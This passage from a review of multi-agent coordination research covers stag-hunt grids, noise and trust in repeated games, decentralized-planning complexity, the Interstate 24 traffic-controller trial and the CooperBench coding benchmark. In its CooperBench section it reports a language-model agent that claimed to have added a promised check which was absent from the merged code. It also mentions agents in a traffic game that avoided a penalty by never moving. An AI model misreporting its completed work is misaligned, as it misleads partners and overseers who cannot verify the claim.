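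*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) examined the effect of map size with two predators and two prey. Agents were trained for 200,000 episodes on either a 5 × 5 or an 8 × 8 grid. The smaller grid has about 280,000 possible states, and the agents visited nearly all of them many times. The larger grid has 11.3 million, but the agents reached only about half and visited most of those only once or twice.

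On the small grid with unlimited stamina, predators that used the best joint action they had learned took 42% less time to capture faster prey. This method never helped on the larger grid, because in most cases the agents had never tried the best joint action. Results may therefore differ between map sizes because the agents had different amounts of experience. The common check of playing against random opponents did not reveal this problem, since the agents on the larger grid still won. One predator can catch prey alone in this game, so the study is useful evidence about exploration but not about trust.

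The same issue affects a study of population size, *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026). Its agents play a donation game, in which a player gives up something so that another gains more, and they learn about each other through gossip. After the same number of steps, the cooperation rate was 73% with 10 agents, 40% with 30 and 34% with 60. The researchers suspect that gossip takes longer to spread through a larger network. If so, training the larger groups for longer might close part of the gap.

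### More agents and more noise

The effect of group size also depends on the learning rule. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tests agents that dislike unequal rewards in groups of up to twelve. In Clean Up, agents that compared their rewards with the others' true rewards collected 820 apples in groups of three but 345 in groups of seven. In a larger group, each agent has more partners it can fall behind. In Escape Room, agents that used their own estimates of the others' rewards kept achieving the best possible result as the group grew from three to twelve. But in Commons Harvest, nearly all the agents with social preferences failed once the group reached nine.

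More neighbours can also make cooperation harder. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places Q-learners at fixed points on a grid and leaves some points empty. Cooperation rose steadily as the population became sparser. Fewer neighbours mean fewer opportunities for exploitation, so this result has more to do with the agents' incentives to cooperate than with how hard cooperation is to discover.

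Noise is the clearest example of complexity damaging trust. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each action had a fixed chance of turning into its opposite. Some agents estimated whether a partner that defected had meant to, while others treated every action as intended. The agents learned their partners' habits while playing and chose actions partly to reduce their own uncertainty, so they are not ordinary reinforcement learners.

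Without noise, both kinds of agent cooperated almost all the time with copies of themselves. At a 5% error rate, the agents that considered intentions cooperated more, but their rate of mutual cooperation collapsed to 25% between error rates of 10% and 15%. If both agents had kept trying to cooperate at 15%, they would still have managed it in 72% of rounds (computed). The errors made each agent expect hostility and retaliate, which confirmed the other's suspicion.

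Cooperation did not collapse in this way when the partner followed tit-for-tat, a fixed rule that copies the other player's last move. In the stag hunt, estimating intentions made less difference. The agents whose cooperation collapsed could cooperate but stopped because of their estimates of their partners' intentions, which is a failure of trust in the strict sense.

The evidence on visibility is less clear. Poorer sensors made traffic lanes more distinct in the experiments by Pal and colleagues. SMACv2 and OvercookedV2 each changed several features at once, so neither isolates the effect of reduced visibility.

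Few controlled studies of this kind exist so far for social dilemmas. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures how far individual and group incentives diverge, but leaves systematic changes such as scarcer resources to future work. For the stag hunt, a useful experiment would combine each of several values of p* with several kinds of stag movement and record how often untrained agents catch the stag together. If the amount of foraging changes with p* when these early catches are equally common, risk is the likely cause. If it changes with the number of early catches at a fixed p*, the agents are failing to discover the hunt.

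## How the games compare with real tasks

Experiments such as the eight stag hunts change a few features of a small game while keeping its rewards constant. A real task differs from a game in many features at once, so anyone applying a game's results to it has to work out which differences matter. Two tasks with published results are useful for comparison. In November 2022, a research consortium put about 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controllers used in this trial. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives pairs of language-model agents different additions to make to the same program. It is also a benchmark, but its tasks come from real open-source software.

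### Ten points of comparison

| | Stag hunt as a payoff table | 5 × 5 stag hunt | Ten-car traffic game | Interstate 24 trial | CooperBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2 | 2 | 10 | about 100 cars among many human drivers | 2, with a small test of 3 and 4 |
| States | 1 | 3,187,800 starting positions | positions and goals of ten cars | continuous positions and speeds | any version of the code |
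| Joint actions per step | 4 | 25 | 9,765,625 | two cruise-control settings per car | any message, edit or command |
| Length of play | one choice | until both agents have a result | many goals in a row | up to three hours a morning | up to 100 actions each |
| Visibility | everything but the partner's choice | the whole grid | own goal and nearby cars | the car ahead, plus delayed traffic data | own copy of the code and incoming messages |
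| Noise | none | random starts and stag movement in some variants | random starts | weather, sensor errors, server faults | wrong or late messages |
| Communication | none | none | none | with a central server, not between cars | free text at any time |
| Turnover of partners | none | none | none, until a newcomer joins | surrounding drivers change constantly | none within a task |
| Payoffs | known | known | known | the designers chose substitutes for the real goal | a clear description, but hidden tests |
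| Cost of error | points | points | points | delays and possible crashes | a failed test; in real use, broken software |

The designer of a game chooses the payoffs and can calculate a critical belief from them. On the highway, the researchers wanted to reduce the fuel used by all the traffic. That total is known only at the end of a drive, which is too little feedback for a learner, so they instead rewarded low fuel use and gentle acceleration at every step. Jang and colleagues point out that a car could best satisfy this goal by stopping, so they limited how large a gap it could leave and penalized it for reaching the limits. In the ten-car traffic game, cars similarly avoided the collision penalty by never moving.

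Where agents can learn depends on how much harm their mistakes cause. An agent can fail thousands of times while training on a stag hunt, but a car can't learn by crashing on a public road. The controllers on Interstate 24 learned in simulation, so their success depended on how closely the simulated drivers resembled real ones.

### What the counts leave out

Under its rules, the 5 × 5 stag hunt has 3,187,800 possible starting positions. The first agent can start on any of 25 squares, the second on any of the other 24 and the stag on any of the remaining 23, which leaves 231 ways to place two identical plants on the last 22 squares. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, while ten cars with five actions each would have 5 to the tenth power, or 9,765,625. In the standard traffic junction, ten cars can only go or brake, so they have 1,024 joint actions (all computed).

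Du and colleagues explain that this exponential growth can make training extremely slow for any algorithm that models joint actions directly. But the counts don't reliably show how hard it is to coordinate.

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, agents learned different behavior in variants with the same number of starting positions. In FFF and FFR, the agents and the stag always start in the same places and only the plants vary, which leaves 231 starting positions (computed). The agents partly learned to hunt in FFF but only foraged in FFR. RRF and RRR both have all 3,187,800 starting positions, and the agents partly learned to hunt in RRF but only foraged in RRR.

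For agents that meet strangers, the number of possible conventions matters more than the number of joint actions. The ten-car traffic game has millions of joint actions but produced only two conventions, left and right. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a communication game with two agents. The speaker knows which of three coloured landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols. The listener then moves, and both score higher the closer it gets to the goal. A code needs a different symbol for each landmark, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. Two pairs that each settle on a code at random will match about once in 6,840 times, while two traffic groups will match half the time. In the experiments, speakers and listeners from separate training runs did badly together.

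The number of joint actions also overstates the difficulty when agents rarely affect each other. Ten cars on ten separate roads have 9,765,625 joint actions, but each car needs to consider only its own five actions. Extra agents can even make learning easier. Du and colleagues cite an argument that, under certain conditions, a growing population keeps pushing agents to explore in a consistent direction instead of settling for a mediocre strategy.

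### Planning with separate views

Complexity theory measures how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with its size. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) applies it to Dec-POMDPs, the team games in which each agent has only a partial view. In the problem it studies, a planner who knows all the rules must decide whether any set of policies can reach a given total reward within a given number of steps.

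| Who acts | What they see | Complexity of the planning problem |
|---|---|---|
| one agent | the whole state | P-complete: solvable in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size |
| one agent | part of the state | PSPACE-complete: solvable with a moderate amount of memory, but probably not quickly |
| two or more agents | a separate part each | NEXP-complete: even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time |

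"Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. No algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, and any exact algorithm will probably take doubly exponential time on the worst cases. With three or more agents, the problem remains this hard even if the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state.

The difficulty comes from the number of possible histories. An agent that sees the whole state can base its action on the state and the time, but one with a partial view may need to consider everything it has seen so far. Suppose two agents each see one of two signals at every step and then choose between two actions. Over three steps, each agent can have 14 different histories (2 + 4 + 8), which gives 16,384 possible policies per agent and about 268 million pairs of policies. A fourth step raises the number of pairs to more than a billion billion.

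Bernstein and colleagues prove their result with a tiling puzzle, in which only certain tiles may lie next to each other on a square floor. In the corresponding game, the environment picks two positions on the floor at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its position, and both lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid floor. The agents can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have worked out a complete tiling in advance. A game on a floor with over a million positions takes only about 40 steps (computed), so even a short game can pose a very large planning problem.

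A lone agent can summarise its history as a set of probabilities, one for each possible state. Two agents with separate views have no common summary, because neither knows what the other has seen. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the lack of a common summary accounts for the increase in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP, and a communication channel that makes all observations public removes that increase. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they studied. The two results are compatible if messages take time or effort, since the agents must then plan when to send them as well as what to do.

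These results are a poor guide to how hard a particular game of fixed size will be, because they concern the hardest cases and the best possible policies. A team may need only a good policy. Goldman and Zilberstein also identify easier classes of problem, such as certain ones in which agents work toward fixed goals without affecting each other's surroundings or observations, and give algorithms that solve some of them exactly in polynomial time.

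They also leave out trust and conventions, because one planner writes the policies for all the agents. That planner can easily solve the lever game by telling both players to pull the first lever, and the stag hunt by telling both to hunt. Independent learners and strangers often fail at these games.

When agents have separate rewards, an equilibrium can be hard to find. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table is PPAD-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. It is easier to find a correlated equilibrium, in which a trusted signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists this problem as solvable in polynomial time for payoff tables. In Markov games, however, a closely related problem is hard if the recommendations may depend only on the current state, even with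 two players who take turns.

### Learned controllers on Interstate 24

Heavy traffic can form stop-and-go waves without an accident or a bottleneck. One driver brakes, the next brakes harder, and the disturbance travels back along the road. A car that leaves a larger gap can slow down gradually and absorb part of the wave. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two-part system that the consortium built to do this. A central server estimated the traffic ahead and sent target speeds to the cars. A controller in each car adjusted its speed while a human driver steered. Outside data on traffic speeds arrived about three minutes late and averaged all lanes over stretches of roughly half a mile, so the server combined it with reports that the cars sent every second.

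Jang and colleagues trained their controller in a single simulated lane. The first car replayed a drive recorded on Interstate 24. One learning car and 24 simulated human drivers followed it, and the human drivers kept their distance according to a standard formula with random disturbances. Training never included a second learning car, so the researchers could use ordinary single-agent PPO. The trial is therefore better evidence about moving a controller from simulation to the road than about learning to coordinate.

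The incentives do resemble those of a social dilemma. A car that leaves a large gap travels more slowly, and much of the benefit goes to the drivers behind it. In one version of the controller, the reward included the average fuel use of the learning car and its followers. With 24 followers, the car's own fuel use counted for 4% of that average (computed), so the reward was almost entirely prosocial. But the trial did not test whether people would choose such a car, since the researchers recruited the drivers and supplied the cars.

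The test ran from Monday to Friday. On Monday, more than 80 cars used their standard cruise control for comparison. Bad weather stopped Tuesday's main test. The learned controller ran in more than 80 cars on Wednesday and Thursday, and in 100 Nissans on Friday, according to Jang and colleagues. But Lee and colleagues count three makes of car in a fleet of 100, and *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* mentions "various control algorithms", so fewer than 100 cars may have had learned controllers.

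Along a 4.2-mile stretch, 276 cameras recorded all the traffic. Vehicles close behind a controlled car varied less in speed than those farther back, and they burned fuel at a lower rate. In slow traffic on Friday, the combined spread of speeds and accelerations was 29% smaller within 300 metres of a controlled car than 300 to 600 metres behind it (computed from the published measure).

These results are consistent with smoother traffic, but Jang and colleagues stress that they cannot know what would have happened without the controlled cars, because traffic differs too much from day to day for a simple comparison. Vehicles close behind a controlled car used less fuel at each moment but also travelled more slowly, so they may not have used less fuel per mile. The main analysis includes Thursday, when the server responded slowly or not at all, which makes it harder to judge what the target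 speeds contributed. The often-quoted 9% energy saving comes from simulation.

### Coding agents that share a program

CooperBench contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Two agents each receive a description of one feature to add and work on separate copies of the code. They cannot see each other's feature descriptions or edits, but they can exchange messages at any time. A program then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. Neither agent can gain by letting the other down, so CooperBench resembles the team games more than the stag hunt or the investment game.

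The features are compatible, but in 77.3% of the tasks the researchers' reference solutions for the two features conflict if merged as they are. For example, both agents may need to change the same function.

Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent assigned both features. The single agent serves the same purpose as the single controller in a grid game. It often succeeded, so many of the tasks were within the models' ability, though it had the advantage of knowing both features. All five models date from 2025, so these scores may not apply to newer ones. Khatua and colleagues also contrast the results with human teams but report no human scores on these tasks.

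The difference between pairs and single agents was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents can spare effort for coordination on easy tasks but not enough on harder ones. However, they define difficulty by how often single agents fail, so single agents rarely succeed on the hardest tasks and pairs can't do much worse.

In a smaller test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent brings another feature, some decline is inevitable. If each agent succeeded independently 83% of the time, all of them would succeed in about 69% of tasks with two agents, 57% with three and 47% with four (computed). The observed rates for three and four agents are lower, which suggests that larger groups had more trouble coordinating.

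Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but did not significantly raise any model's success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents often agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents kept their edits apart but never discussed the values their code needed to share. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of tasks, compared with 51.5% for those that didn't. This is a correlation, and pairs that begin with a plan may differ in other ways.

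The researchers read 50 failures to find their causes. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents failed to exchange the information they needed. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had no access to that copy of the code, so it could not verify the report.

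Relying on such a promise requires the same kind of trust as the stag hunt, because the partner has no motive to lie but may still not deliver. Khatua and colleagues suggest, but did not test, the explanation that models learn to doubt claims they cannot verify. This doubt is sensible with users who may try to mislead the model but unhelpful with a partner whose work it cannot see.

Khatua and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. Groups of agents scored 39–70% below a single agent in one, and models that could solve a task alone did worse in the other when they had to collaborate. They note that in most earlier tests, agents took turns or could see the same things, which makes coordination easier than in CooperBench.

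### What has carried over

The best example of a result that moved from a small setting to a real one comes from traffic research. Cars driving in a circle meet no exits, junctions or lane closures, so a jam can come only from the way people drive. Lee and colleagues report that researchers reproduced such jams on a ring road in 2016 and showed that partly automated driving could reduce them. Another team then trained a controller in simulation that achieved the same effect, and the two teams later worked together on the highway trial. The trial's results suggest that the effect also exists on a real road, but they don't show how large it is.

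A system trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning controls variable speed limits on the same highway, at 67 overhead gantries along a 17-mile stretch. The published assessment of the system is preliminary.

Findings about communication have carried over less well to real tasks. Messages prevented most failures in the standard traffic junction game but did not improve success for the coding agents in CooperBench. The cars had learned what to send by training together, while the coding agents could discuss anything in plain language but had not trained together on the task. The benefit of messages in the game may therefore depend on joint training, which separately developed agents would lack.

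Agents also do worse when they move from one artificial setting to another. The Tartu driving policy broke rules in CARLA that its training simulator had not enforced, and agents in the Concordia contest scored lower on new stories than on the public ones. Both results are reasons not to assume that a score will carry over, though neither shows how the agents would do in a real task.

A direct test would score many models on a small game and on a real task, then check whether the same models do well on both. CoopEval and CooperBench both include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of Qwen3-30B, but two models are too few for such a comparison. The two benchmarks also measure different things, because only CoopEval gives players a reason to defect.

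### Small games or realistic ones

The main argument for small games is that a researcher can change one thing and keep the rest the same. Jang and colleagues could replay the same recorded drive in simulation, first with ordinary simulated drivers and then with learned controllers, and attribute the difference to the controllers. They could not do this on the highway, where traffic conditions change from day to day. Failures are also easier to explain in small games. In the lever game, researchers only need to look at which levers the players pulled, whereas the CooperBench researchers had to infer the causes of failure from conversations and code, and another reader might classify some of their 50 cases differently.

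The argument for realistic settings is that small games such as the stag hunt leave out problems that can decide the result, and a larger grid would not reveal them. On the Monday of the highway trial, the speed setting jumped to 59 miles per hour when a car had stopped. Small GPS errors gave stationary cars the wrong heading, which mattered because the controller was meant to run in only one direction. The researchers also had to limit how abruptly the controller could change the speed setting because drivers found the ride uncomfortable.

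Even CooperBench leaves out much of what makes joint work difficult. Each feature comes with a description, examples and a list of possibly relevant files, and each agent keeps the same partner throughout. Human developers often start from a vague request, learn halfway through that it has changed, and take over work from colleagues who have left. An agent may therefore do well in CooperBench and still struggle with unclear goals or a new partner.

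Researchers can combine the two approaches by finding a likely cause in a realistic task and then testing it in a controlled experiment. For example, they could require a random half of the pairs in CooperBench to begin with a plan, to see whether planning itself prevents conflicts. They could also start with a small game and add features of the real task one at a time, such as a delay in what agents see or a partner who leaves halfway through.

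Contracts, the most effective mechanism overall in CoopEval, could also be tested on shared code. Khatua and colleagues propose something similar, in which agents make promises that their partners can check. But contracts in CoopEval work by making defection less profitable, and the coding agents broke promises when they had nothing to gain. A penalty alone might therefore change little, but an automatic check for the promised code would at least alert the partner before the merge.
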